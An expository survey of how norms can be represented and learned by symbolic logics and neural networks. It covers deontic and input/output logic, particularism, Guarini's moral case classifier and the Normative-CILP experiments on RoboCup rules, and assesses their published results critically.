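# Learning and Applying Norms in Neural and Statistical Systems

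## What is a norm, and what does it mean to learn one without symbolic rules?

A norm is a standard of conduct in a group or institution that makes some behaviour obligatory, permissible or prohibited, and that people can violate. Traffic laws, club rules and table manners are all norms. Engineers who want a machine to respect norms have traditionally used symbolic normative reasoning, in which they write the norms as explicit logical rules and a program derives from them, by fixed steps, what someone must or may do in a given case. Alternatively, a neural network or statistical program can learn from examples of conduct, punishment or writing about conduct, adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits the examples. Researchers have tried this since the connectionist experiments of the 1990s, and large language models acquire most of their ability to write about norms this way.

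A library might have three rules: phones must be silent, staff are exempt, and anyone whose phone rings must leave. The first is an obligation, which amounts to a prohibition on ringing. The second is an exception, a more specific norm that overrides the general one. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only once someone has failed in another duty. Even this small example poses problems for logicians, and different ones for networks.

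### Norms and regularities

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, some action in some context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Taking milk in coffee is a widespread preference rather than a norm, because nobody insists that others do the same. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people do demand it of each other. The definition doesn't require punishment, since a community might uphold a norm without ever having had to punish anyone. Under this definition, an observer can't identify a norm just by counting how often people behave a certain way. If no phone rings in a library for a week, the library may have a rule of silence, or the building may have no signal.

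This fits social norms better than posted ones. A library rule is in force as soon as the librarian posts it, before any reader has obeyed it, so a definition that covers institutions cannot require that people already comply. Philosophers also disagree about social norms. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), the report of an interdisciplinary seminar, includes a talk by Kai Spiekermann comparing two leading accounts, one game-theoretic and one that treats norms as clusters of attitudes. The accounts differ on particular examples, but social practices and people's expectations of one another are central to both.

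On either account, how often people do something gives a learning machine only weak evidence that they must do it. Lapses are also weak evidence that they need not, because an obligation still holds when people violate it.

### Obligation and permission in standard deontic logic

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition. Its reference system, standard deontic logic, takes one operator, O, as basic, where Op means "it is obligatory that p", and defines permission and prohibition using O and negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains in detail how to picture these definitions. Of all the ways the world might be, the acceptable ones are those in which everything obligatory happens. The status of p depends on which of these acceptable worlds p holds in.

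| Status of p | Definition | Acceptable worlds in which p holds | For an ordinary reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Op | all | the phone is silent |
| Prohibited | O¬p | none | the phone rings |
| Permissible | ¬O¬p | at least one | the reader brings a newspaper |
| Omissible | ¬Op | not all | the reader brings a newspaper |

These four statuses form the deontic square. Whatever is obligatory is also permissible, and whatever is prohibited is also omissible. Obligatory and omissible contradict each other, as do prohibited and permissible. Bringing a newspaper is both permissible and omissible, which makes it optional. Given the definitions, the whole square depends on the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and prohibited, which real rulebooks often violate. The inferences look trivial to a person, but Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) found in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language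 Models* that even the best of the language models they tested were often inconsistent when inferring "permitted" from "obligatory".

The contrary-to-duty rule is where the system fails. Write r for "the phone rings" and l for "the reader leaves", and suppose the library also wants readers with silent phones to stay in the seats they have booked. A natural translation is:

- O¬r (phones must be silent)
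- O(¬r → ¬l) (it ought to be that a reader with a silent phone stays)
- r → Ol (if the phone rings, the reader must leave)
- r (the phone rings)

The duty of silence and the seat rule together imply a duty to stay (O¬l), while the leaving rule and the ringing phone imply a duty to leave (Ol). Standard deontic logic does not allow both duties at once, so an ordinary set of library rules becomes contradictory as soon as somebody breaks one.

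Rewriting the conditionals does not help. If the leaving rule becomes O(r → l), it follows from the duty of silence alone and adds nothing. That duty would also make it obligatory that a reader whose phone rings bursts into song. If the seat rule becomes ¬r → O¬l, it follows from the fact that the phone rang, because this logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. Roderick Chisholm published the puzzle in 1963, using a story about a man who ought to help his neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone now accepts that the system cannot express such conditional duties faithfully.

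Logicians then divided over which inference to restrict. Factual detachment is the inference from "if the phone rings, the reader ought to leave" and the fact that it rings to a duty to leave. Deontic detachment is the inference from the duty of silence and "if the phone is silent, the reader ought to stay" to a duty to stay. Accepting both without limits brings back the conflict between leaving and staying. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* introduces the problem with an example from James Forrester: Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if Smith does kill Jones, Smith ought to do it gently. The example is a reason to limit factual detachment, because it would be odd if a murder that Smith will commit tomorrow, and could still avoid, created a duty today to murder gently. One compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it.

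### The library in input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre built input/output logic around a different objection. They hold that norms are neither true nor false. People can respect norms, ignore them, or criticise them in light of other norms, but "phones must be silent" does not describe anything. *What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2003) therefore represents a norm as a pair (a, x), where a is a situation and x is what ought to be the case in it. If t is a condition that always holds, the duty of silence is (t, ¬r) and the leaving rule is (r, l).

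The simplest version starts with the facts and everything that follows from them by ordinary logic. It collects the x of every pair whose a is on that list, then adds whatever follows logically from what it has collected. In symbols, out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))), where G is the set of norms, A the facts and Cn the operation of drawing all logical consequences. The facts are input and do not automatically appear in the output. The phone is ringing, for example, but r is not among the things that ought to be. Makinson and van der Torre also study variants that let the input through, and the strongest of these collapses into classical logic and so loses the distinction between what is and what ought to be.

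Given the input r, the output contains l, as it should, but also ¬r, meaning that the phone ought not to be ringing. This is a correct reproach, but it doesn't help the reader decide what to do if the phone has already rung. The remedy is to use only the largest subsets of G whose output is consistent with the facts. The duty of silence contradicts r and drops out, the leaving rule stays, and the result is that the reader must leave. The method extends to further layers of misconduct. Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *The Input/Output Logic Framework*, work through a case with a broken promise, a missing apology and a duty to be ashamed. The library equivalent would be a rule that readers who refuse to leave lose their cards, which is the only norm that remains for a reader who stays after a ring.

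As written, both pairs apply to everyone, so a librarian whose phone rings would have to leave even though staff are exempt. Adding the exemption to the conditions gives (¬s, ¬r) and (r ∧ ¬s, l), where s means "is a member of staff" and ∧ means "and". Neither rule now applies to the librarian, but the system also can't apply them to a stranger whose status is unknown, because it cannot derive ¬s. Most people would want the system to require silence by default unless the person turns out to be staff. This requires defeasible rules, meaning rules whose conclusions can be defeated by further information.

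Exceptions and violations also require opposite priorities, and *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) calls for a mechanism that can handle both. After the cutting back, the output lacks the duty of silence both for a reader whose phone rang and for an exempt librarian, though only the reader did anything wrong. Keeping the uncut output as well restores the distinction. For the reader, the uncut output contains ¬r, which contradicts the facts, and this contradiction marks a violation.

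Makinson and van der Torre acknowledge other weaknesses. The result can depend on how the rules are worded. If one rule reads "phones must be silent and bags must go in the lockers", a ringing phone removes the whole rule, including the duty about bags. If the rule is split in two, the duty about bags survives. They consider splitting every rule in advance but remark that this "looks suspiciously like hacking". Another question is when rules should be removed at all. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) follows an older view that the input is settled, since nobody can undo what has occurred. But a phone that is still ringing can be switched off, and in that case the duty of silence is the guidance its owner needs.

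So the symbolic reasoner can handle the library example, but only if a person supplies the rules and facts in the right form. We can inspect every step of its reasoning.

### Networks, subsymbolic representation and weighted rules

A neural network consists of units joined by weights, which are numbers that measure each connection's strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes such networks as simplified models of the brain. In a typical network, each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up and passes the total through a fixed curve. One unit is enough to represent the leaving rule. For example, it could have an input for "phone rings" with weight 6, an input for "is staff" with weight −6, a constant of −3, and a curve that converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. A reader whose phone rings gets 6 − 3 = 3, which becomes about 0.95, meaning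 the reader must leave. A librarian whose phone rings and a reader whose phone is silent both get −3, which becomes about 0.05, meaning they need not leave.

Training sets those weights automatically, starting from random values. The training program presents a case with the right answer, measures the error in the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, using the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. Backpropagation computes these derivatives through many layers of units. After enough cases, the outputs fit the examples.

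The one-unit network is still easy to read because a person labelled its inputs "rings" and "staff". Networks that work from microphones, cameras or text have no such labels inside. In the classic account, *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argues that the numerical variables in connectionist models correspond to fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use to describe a task, which is why the models are called "subsymbolic". In such a network, being staff might be a pattern spread across thousands of activations, each of which also contributes to other patterns, so no single part can be identified as the exemption. Smolensky did not dismiss rules, because a network that satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once can behave, at a higher level of description, as though it followed hard rules. This leaves open how closely the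 behaviour matches the rule in cases unlike the training examples.

A system can be neural without being subsymbolic, since one can build a network directly out of logical rules. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) discusses this approach, called neural-symbolic computing, alongside input/output logic. Much of the work on learning norms from data also uses no subsymbolic representation. The program starts with a list of written candidate rules and estimates the probability of each. Assuming that learning from data must be subsymbolic is a more common mistake than assuming that neural networks must be.

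Suppose such a statistical norm learner initially gives "phones must be silent" a 10 per cent chance. Twenty readers then sit with silent phones. If a phone stays silent 98 per cent of the time under the rule and 90 per cent of the time without it, Bayes' theorem raises the probability to about 38 per cent. If the learner instead sees a single reader sent out after a ring, which has a 60 per cent chance of happening under the rule and a 1 per cent chance without it, the probability rises from 10 to about 87 per cent. The figures are invented, but a visible sanction really is stronger evidence than quiet compliance. The rule remains a readable sentence throughout, and only the learner's confidence in it changes. The drawback is that the learner can only find rules already on its list. If no candidate rule mentions staff, it cannot learn that they are exempt, however much evidence it sees,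 whereas a network could pick up the right behaviour from cases without anyone having thought of the category.

Ciabattoni and colleagues describe the engineering trade-off in similar terms. Symbolic methods can require a lot of computation and handle sensory data and chance poorly. Machine learning is efficient and adaptable in those areas, but it lacks modularity and transparency, and it was unclear to the participants how it would extend to complex systems of norms.

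### Detecting, representing, applying, justifying

The statement that a machine "has learned a norm" can refer to four different achievements.

Norm detection is working out from data which norms are in force, as the observer in the quiet library tries to do. Representing a norm means holding it in a form that can guide later decisions, whether as a pair (r, l) or as a pattern of weights. Applying a norm means establishing the relevant facts, such as that a noise was a ringing phone and that the person is not staff, and then reaching the right verdict. Violation detection, deciding whether a given act breaks a norm, is one way of applying it. Justifying the verdict means giving the conditions that actually support it, in this case that the phone rang and its owner was a reader without an exemption.

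Success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another. The one-unit network applies the leaving rule but has not detected any norm, because its trainer supplied the answers. A language model may recite the library's rules and still break them. In a talk that Ciabattoni and colleagues include, Jan Broersen argued that systems like ChatGPT can answer ethical questions but do not base their own conduct on that knowledge. A camera system might send out the right people because it has learned that staff wear lanyards, but it would then let a reader with a lanyard stay.

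A working group at the same seminar distinguished explanation, how the system reached its decision, from justification, an argument that the decision is acceptable, which someone can construct afterwards without knowing how the system works. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson draws a related distinction between explainability, the capacity to give human-readable justifications for an output, and inspectability, the degree to which people can examine the internal state and find the true path from input to output. "The reader's phone rang" may justify the lanyard detector's verdict, but it is a false explanation of how the detector reached it.

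### What human norm competence demands

Malle and colleagues ask what human norms are like and what an artificial agent would need to hold them. Their agent must distinguish prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions, and it must recognise contexts, because norms are highly context-specific. When they asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes, 95 per cent of the norms mentioned each belonged to only one scene. People also agreed on some norms much more than others. Among the eight norms named most often for a scene, prevalence ranged from 94 per cent down to 21 per cent. They present these as initial results and give no sample sizes, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

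Norms also vary in strength. English phrases for them range from "it is suggested" to "it is required", and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and people largely agree on the order. Malle and colleagues therefore replace the all-or-nothing operator of deontic logic with a number attached to an action in a context: 0 for prohibited, 0.5 for optional, 1 for prescribed. A confidence interval around the number reflects prevalence. When norms conflict, the agent should break the weaker one. For example, if a library reader's phone rings while she is helping someone who has fainted, she cannot both leave, as one norm requires, and keep helping, as the other does. Malle and colleagues also propose that norms form networks, with widely shared ones at the core and weaker ones at the edge. They illustrate this with a map of the prescriptions people produced when shown a picture of a library.

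A graded scale suits numerical learners well, but it captures the contrary-to-duty rule less well. In this format, "the phone has rung" is just another context, in which leaving scores high, and the score doesn't record that the context arose through a breach. To detect the breach, an agent would have to compare the ringing with the separate norm of silence.

Malle and colleagues argue that people learn norms from four kinds of evidence: explicit instruction, the behaviour of others, the advantages and disadvantages of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval. Each kind has gaps. For example, obeying a prohibition usually leaves nothing to observe, and people are rarely praised for standing in line. Malle and colleagues therefore recommended a hybrid approach, in which the agent starts with a set of written norms and revises them through learning.

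Their strongest objection to pure learning concerns representation. Agents trained on observation, rewards or sanctions learn to behave in accordance with a pattern, but "they cannot express what they have learned", only that an action came out best. They cannot recognise a conflict of norms because they have no norms to compare. The objection dates from 2019, and language models have since changed how far it applies. When asked about the woman helping the person who fainted, a language model can name the duty to leave and the duty to help, and say which should take priority. But its answer cannot establish whether those norms produced its decision.

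## Can a neural network represent a norm at all?

Malle and colleagues treated an agent that cannot state its norms as incomplete. Some philosophers doubt that people need general moral rules, and have pointed to neural networks to explain how anyone could judge well without them. The dispute is between generalists, who stress principles, and particularists, who stress cases. *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) describes it as a disagreement about how ethical reasoning works rather than about which acts are wrong, so the two sides could agree on every verdict.

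### Moral judgement without principles

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, believes that moral questions have right answers but that people don't need principles to find them. *A particularistic moral mind* (Marrone, 2021) criticises this position, summarising it as the view that acting morally is not a matter of applying principles to cases and that a moral person is not someone who has principles.

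Dancy's main argument is that a feature can count in favour of an act in one setting and against it in another. In the library, a ringing phone is normally a reason for its owner to leave. But suppose the library hosts a charity phone-in one afternoon, with volunteers taking calls at the desks. A ringing phone is now a reason for its owner to stay. If any feature can reverse like this, no general statement about what it counts for or against is reliable.

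People who believe in moral principles can respond to an exception by writing a better principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* discusses killing in self-defence, where they can say that "killing is wrong" was the wrong principle and that the right one includes an exception for self-defence. Particularists answer that even when the amended principle gives the right verdict, the act is permissible because of the particular combination of features, in this case that the victim was an aggressor and that the killer's own life was at stake.

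Particularists then have to explain how people learn to tell right from wrong. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith asked how anyone who has seen some right and wrong acts could judge new ones if the right ones share no pattern. Dancy suggested in 1999 that neural networks might show how. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) splits this suggestion into two claims: that networks can generalise from learned cases to new ones, and that they can do so without any general rules, principles or standards.

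A network with a hidden layer, meaning units between the inputs and the output, can let the same feature count for an action in one case and against it in another, as Dancy thinks reasons can. In the one-unit network for the leaving rule, the weight on "phone rings" was 6, so ringing always pushed towards leaving. A single unit cannot represent the phone-in, because that weight would have to be positive on ordinary days and negative during the phone-in. In a network with a hidden layer, one hidden unit can respond to a ringing phone on an ordinary day and another to a silent phone during the phone-in, and both can push towards leaving.

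Paul Churchland (1998) sketched a more general account of how this could amount to moral knowledge and moral learning. Each case a network processes can be treated as a point in a space, with the activation of each hidden unit as one coordinate. Training moves the points until cases that call for the same response are close together, and the network responds to a new case according to the region it falls in. Churchland did not expect neuroscience to replace ethics. He thought a theory of the brain could at most explain how people produce and use things like theories of distributive justice and bodies of criminal law.

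Not everybody who drew on this research became a particularist. *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996) used results from parallel distributed processing, another name for connectionism, to argue for a middle position, that moral knowledge is general but exceptionless rules are an unproductive way to think about it.

### Why generalists want principles

Principles are also useful after a judgement, for explaining it and for teaching. A reader whom the librarian sends out may ask why, and a parent who corrects a child wants the child to apply the correction next time. Saying that one case is like another doesn't help much until somebody says in what respect, because any two cases share infinitely many similarities. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (Guarini, 2010) gives the example that the people in any two cases are alike in not being one fish, in not being two fish, and so on. Only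 some similarities matter, and we seem to need a general standard to pick those out.

Generalists can accept that the standard has exceptions. In a companion article to the 2013 chapter, Guarini distinguishes total standards from contributory ones. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, then Jill did wrong if she killed Jack, whatever else is true. If it is a contributory standard, the killing counts against what Jill did, but she acted in self-defence, which counts in favour and may outweigh the killing. Dancy rejects contributory standards too, because the phone-in is supposed to show that the same feature can count against an act in one case and in favour of it in another. A generalist can reply that we can state the conditions for the reversal ("except during a phone-in"), which leaves the question of how many such conditions there are.

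This is why Guarini gives so much weight to whether a standard is "surveyable", meaning short and simple enough for a person to reason with consciously. In principle, anyone could write out the complete behaviour of a trained network as one enormous rule. If the rule filled a thousand encyclopaedia volumes, a computer might still apply it, but nobody could use it to teach, object or give a reason. So the claim that a network works without rules is ambiguous. It may mean that no rule describes the network's behaviour, which is false for any network with a finite range of inputs, or that no short rule does, which has to be checked case by case.

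H. L. A. Hart made a related argument about words in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he argued that legal rules have an "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car or roller skates. A longer definition would have unclear cases of its own, because lawmakers cannot foresee everything people will bring to a park. Hart still thought that rules settle most cases and that judges have to use discretion in the unclear ones, so he was not a particularist.

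Learned similarity has a more modest role under open texture than in Dancy's account. Before a symbolic reasoner can apply "no vehicles", somebody or something has to decide whether the object in question counts as a vehicle. A network could learn to make that decision from past rulings, and the written rule could then determine the verdict.

### Guarini's networks for moral cases

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, tested Dancy's suggestion. He trained neural networks to classify moral cases as acceptable or unacceptable, tested them on new cases, and then examined whether such a network could revise its original classifications. The simulations suggested that non-trivial classification might be possible without principles, but reclassification proved "more problematic".

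In a later version of the network, the Moral Case Classifier, every case involves two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom either kills the other or allows the other to die. The description may add any of six motives and eight consequences. For example, "Jill kills Jack to make money" is impermissible, but it is permissible for Jill to kill Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, with the result that many innocent people live. The network has eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, which should give 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible.

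The network receives one phrase at a time: the code for Jill, then the code for killing, then the code for Jack, and so on. After each phrase, the program copies the 24 hidden values to 24 extra "context" units, which feed them back in with the next phrase. This gives the network a memory of the case so far.

The simulations Guarini reports in the companion article used 59 training cases, 267 test cases and two training methods. In straight training, the network had to output 0 until the description was complete and only then give a verdict. In subcase training, it had to give a verdict on each partial description as the phrases arrived. Some networks that could not learn by straight training learned by subcase training, and when both methods worked, subcase training was always faster.

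To train a network on partial descriptions, the trainer must decide what it should output for "Jill kills Jack" before any motive or consequence has appeared. Marking that fragment impermissible and some of its extensions permissible amounts to teaching a default and its exceptions. The training signal therefore has the structure of a rule, even though the trainer never writes one down.

The network's internal representations also have some of that structure. Guarini plotted all 326 cases by their hidden activations, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The direction of greatest variation separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. The network had received no information about which cases were similar, so the similarity space was a by-product of learning the verdicts. Guarini argues that contributory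 standards describe this space better than Dancy's holism does, because features such as killing or self-defence tend to push in a consistent direction even where other features outweigh them.

A particularist can object that a standard an analyst reads off the network afterwards is not one the network used. That seems right, but it isn't enough to defend Dancy's second claim. If a few contributory standards summarise the network's behaviour well, the network is not an example of competence without a pattern. The experiment supports the first claim, that networks can generalise from cases, but only in a very small domain: two people, two kinds of act, and 14 motives and consequences. All the verdicts came from one philosopher's training set.

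### Why changing a verdict is harder

People sometimes change their minds about a case because it resembles another. Guarini uses a well-known example from Judith Thomson's 1971 article on abortion. You wake up in hospital connected to a famous violinist, who needs your kidneys for nine months to survive. Many people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson suggested that the case resembles pregnancy resulting from rape, and the comparison led some people who had judged the two cases differently to change their view of abortion.

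The training set reflected the initial view of someone who judges killing and allowing to die differently. The network learned that allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden is permissible, and that killing someone for the same reason is impermissible. Guarini then examined a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified the case as impermissible, in line with its training. But in the space of hidden activations, the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, measured by a distance that accounts for each group's spread.

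These two facts are compatible because the network has two sets of weights. The weights between the input and hidden layers determine where a case lies relative to others, and the weights between the hidden layer and the output determine the verdict. In the second set, the killing outweighed everything else. The network is a plausible small model of a person who reaches a verdict but has an uneasy sense that the case resembles others with the opposite verdict.

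The network can't act on the tension, however. If a label is mistaken, further training only makes the network reproduce the mistake more exactly. A person can argue that the two cases are alike in every way that matters, that treating them differently without naming a relevant difference would be incoherent, and that one of the verdicts must therefore be given up. Guarini says that the network cannot represent or offer reasons, to itself or to others, and proposes that its hidden activations could serve as input to a separate reasoning process.

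Such a process could search for cases that lie nearer to the opposite group and flag them for review. But it would still have to decide which of two conflicting verdicts to give up, and "treat like cases alike unless you can name a relevant difference" is itself a general standard, though one about how to reason rather than about killing. Particularists might accept a standard of that kind, but they would find it harder to explain how anyone could name the relevant difference without implying that it would matter in other cases too.

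### Building norms into a network

The Moral Case Classifier began with random weights and later developed something like a standard. One can also start from written norms and construct a network that obeys them. In 1999, Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha published a method for constructing networks from ordinary logic programs, the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming system (CILP). In *Learning and Reasoning about Norms using Neural-Symbolic Systems*, Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues (2012) adapted CILP to a fragment of input/output logic and called the result Normative-CILP.

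The two formalisms fit together well because both keep inputs and outputs apart. Ordinary CILP connects each output back to the input of the same name, since a logic program can use whatever it derives as a fact. Normative-CILP leaves those connections out, because a robot that ought to pass the ball has not necessarily passed it.

The construction has six steps:

1. Split each norm until it has conditions joined only by "and", and a single conclusion. "If a or b, then c and d" becomes four rules.
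2. Treat each negative conclusion as an item in its own right, because CILP accepts only positive ones. "Do not hit" becomes a separate label with no built-in connection to "hit".
3. Where one rule has priority over another, add to the weaker rule the condition that the stronger rule's special circumstances are not known to hold.
4. Use each permission in the same way, to switch off the prohibition it overrides, and then discard the permission.
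5. Create an input unit for each condition, a hidden unit for each remaining rule, and an output unit for each obligation.
6. Connect each condition to its rule with a positive link, or a negative link if the condition is "not known that", and connect each rule to its obligation with a positive link.

A hidden unit then becomes active only if all its rule's conditions hold, and an output unit becomes active if the hidden unit for at least one of its rules is active.

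The phrase "not known that" stands for negation as failure, written ∼, which treats a statement as false unless something establishes it. The library rules lacked such a default. If ∼s ("not known to be staff") replaces ¬s, the duty of silence also covers people whose status is unknown, and it stops applying as soon as the input "staff" is active.

### The RoboCup example by hand

Boella and colleagues tested the method on rules from RoboCup, a competition in which robots play football. They used the 2007 rules, simplified to teams of two, and added instructions from an imaginary coach, such as passing the ball when an opponent approaches. Two of the rules form a contrary-to-duty pair:

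- A robot must not hit an opponent: (⊤, O¬hit), where ⊤ means "always".
- If it does hit one, it must minimise the impact: (hit, O minimise).

The second rule has priority and its only condition is "hit", so the first rule gets the added condition that no hit is known and becomes (∼hit, O¬hit). The network needs one input unit, two hidden units and two output units.

The simpler numbers from the library example are enough here, although CILP has its own formulas for the weights. The first hidden unit, for "do not hit", has a constant of 3 and a weight of −6 from the input. The second, for "minimise", has a constant of −3 and a weight of 6. Each output unit has a constant of −3 and a weight of 6 from its own hidden unit. If there is no hit, the first hidden unit receives 3, which the curve turns into about 0.95. Its output unit then receives −3 + 6 × 0.95, or about 2.7, which the curve turns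 into 0.94. The same steps give the other values.

| Unit | No hit (input 0) | Hit (input 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit for "do not hit" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hidden unit for "minimise" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Output: must not hit | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Output: must minimise impact | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The weight of −6 encodes the priority. Without it, the first hidden unit would stay at 0.95 even in a collision, and the robot would receive both obligations, including one it could no longer fulfil.

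The negative link also removes information that one might want to keep, since after a collision the network no longer indicates that the robot should not have hit anyone. The same thing happened in the library example, where cutting back the output made the offender look like the exempt librarian. *On the Relationship between I-O Logic and Connectionism* (Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, 2010), which describes a forerunner of the system, had proposed a remedy. For every rule "if a, then b ought to be", it adds another rule that activates a violation unit when a holds and b is false. Its example is a cottage that ought to have no fence but whose fence, if it has one, ought to be white. A brown fence activates the violation units for both norms, while a white fence activates only the first. In the robot's case, a third hidden unit would switch on a "violation" output whenever the input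 "hit" was active.

### What the soundness proof covers

Boella and colleagues prove that for any set of norms in the required form, the method produces a network that computes the same obligations as the corresponding logic program. Specifically, the network computes the program's answer set, the set of conclusions the program supports when every "not known that" condition is checked against that same set. The proof uses an earlier theorem about CILP and requires the program to have only one answer set, which excludes certain kinds of circular rules.

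So a neural network can represent norms, including exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations, in a definite sense. But the proof applies only to the network as built, and does not guarantee that every rule will survive once backpropagation starts to change the weights.

The proof also compares the network with the rewritten rules, so it would not reveal a mistake in the rewriting. One of the RoboCup rules permits the goalkeeper to use its hands inside its own area. Under the instructions for priorities, the programmer must negate each of the stronger rule's extra conditions. Applied literally, this turns the ban on hands into "if the robot is not known to be the goalkeeper and is not known to be inside its own area, it must not use its hands". An ordinary defender standing in its own area would then be exempt from the ban, as would a goalkeeper at the other end of the pitch. The two conditions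 have to be negated as a pair. A single hidden unit can do this if its constant is 9 and each condition has a weight of −6. One condition alone leaves a total of 3, which keeps the ban in force, while both together bring the total to −3, which lifts it.

In the 2010 design, the negative link runs from the stronger rule's hidden unit to the weaker rule's output. This avoids the problem because the hidden unit is active only when all of the stronger rule's conditions hold. But inhibiting an output works against every rule that supports it, not just the weaker rule.

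The fragment of logic is also small. It is propositional, so it can represent whole statements such as "the opponent is approaching" but not "every player who is touching an opponent", and each new individual needs new input units. It also excludes obligations that contain an "or". Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, in *Embedding Normative Reasoning into Neural Symbolic Systems*, defend this exclusion by arguing that norms are meant to regulate a system and not to introduce uncertainty. But an "or" can give people a choice without introducing uncertainty, as when a library tells borrowers to return a lost book or pay for it.

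The network doesn't address Hart's problem either. It has an input for "opponent approaching", and whoever sets that input has already decided how near and how fast an opponent must be to count as approaching.

### How much the networks learned

The reason to put rules into a network, rather than leave them in a logic program, is that the network can then learn more rules from examples. In robot soccer, if the referee repeatedly punishes robots for kicking the ball backwards, the network can train on those situations and learn a prohibition that nobody wrote down.

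The full set had 29 rules, and the networks had 16 output units. Boella and colleagues measured both the share of test cases with every output right and the share of individual outputs that were right. The difference can be large. In their example, if one case has all 16 outputs right and another has 15, only half the cases are fully correct, but 31 of the 32 outputs are. They trained each network for 100 cycles and used ten-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the cases into ten parts, testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine, and averaging the results.

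| Starting point | Every output right | Single outputs right |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all 29 rules to learn | 5.13% | 45.25% |
| 20 rules built in, 9 to learn | 5.38% | 49.19% |
| Nearly all rules built in (best result) | 91.18% | 98.01% |

Boella and colleagues present the first two rows as an advantage for built-in knowledge, but the difference is very slight, and they report neither the number of test cases nor the variation between runs. Both networks got fewer than half of the single outputs right, which is worse than tossing a coin for each one. They had still learned something, because they sometimes got all 16 outputs right, which coin tosses would almost never do. They seem to have handled a few cases completely and many others poorly.

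The second row is puzzling, because a network that starts with 20 correct rules out of 29 should do better than chance. Training may have damaged the rules that were already there. Testing the same network before training would have helped settle this, but the published results do not include such a test. To make the comparison fair, Boella and colleagues gave the random network as many hidden units as the network with built-in rules, whose size was determined by those rules. But a network that has to learn all 29 rules from scratch might need more units, and they did not try other sizes.

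In the second experiment, they increased the number of built-in rules two at a time, starting from 20, so that fewer remained to learn. Accuracy stayed low for the first two steps and rose steeply in the last two, reaching the figures in the bottom row. They interpret this as a direct relation between initial knowledge and performance, and note that a network built from more rules also has more connections. But much of the rise occurs simply because a network that already contains almost every rule can give most of the right answers without learning anything. Here too, they do not report the accuracy before training.

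The third experiment gives the best evidence of learning. Boella and colleagues removed the priorities from three contrary-to-duty pairs, so the network at first produced both the obligation the robot could no longer fulfil and the one that should replace it. They then trained it on a mixture of normal situations and violations. In the test, it produced only the replacement obligation in 95 per cent of cases when the robot had to minimise an unavoidable collision, 93 per cent when it had to break off physical contact with an opponent, and 87 per cent when it was wrongly touching the ball with its hands.

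The system learned only the order of priority among obligations that were already in the network, although Boella and colleagues say that it learned new contrary-to-duty obligations. In the two-rule example, this would mean learning only the weight of −6. The test set was also limited to situations in which a violation had occurred. A network that had stopped prohibiting collisions would have passed the first of these tests. The normal situations in the training set make that unlikely, but measuring accuracy on new normal situations would have ruled it out.

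The experiments suggest that training can fill small gaps in a nearly complete rulebook. They give little reason to think that this method could learn a rulebook from examples, and they do not show that a network is the best tool for filling the gaps. Inductive logic programming searches for written rules that fit the examples, so its output would have been readable from the start. Boella and colleagues acknowledge that it should be able to learn the same kind of program, but they leave the comparison for later.

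### Permissions, dilemmas and reading the rules back

Permissions disappear when the network is built, so it treats anything that no active rule forbids as permitted. This matches the definition of "permissible" in standard deontic logic, but the network does not distinguish the goalkeeper, whom a rule expressly allows to use its hands, from a robot doing something that the rules never mention. The difference matters when norms change, the situation Boella and colleagues had in mind. If the coach adds a second ban on using hands, the network no longer contains the goalkeeper's permission to override it, and someone has to rebuild the network from the written rules.

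The 2012 system also excludes dilemmas, in which two obligations conflict and neither arises from a violation. In the earlier work, Boella and colleagues considered Sartre's soldier, who has a duty to kill and a moral obligation not to. They let the user decide which rule takes priority, and chose the soldier's duty because it was more specific. Without such a decision, the network would activate both outputs. Because "kill" and "do not kill" are separate labels with no logical connection, the conflict would not make the network inconsistent, as it would standard deontic logic, but the network would also not detect it.

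The most serious gap is that Boella and colleagues did not turn the trained network back into rules. Neural-symbolic systems are supposed to include a procedure for this, and d'Avila Garcez and colleagues had already proposed one for CILP, but the 2012 paper leaves an extraction module to future work. Before training, it is clear which norm a hidden unit represents. Training changes the weights, so a unit labelled "do not hit" may then respond to something else as well. High accuracy would not rule this out. In 1993, Trevor Bench-Capon used networks trained on an invented welfare benefit to show that a network can get nearly all its cases right while missing one of the benefit's conditions. Some hybrid systems avoid the difficulty by keeping the written rules outside the network, where training cannot change them.

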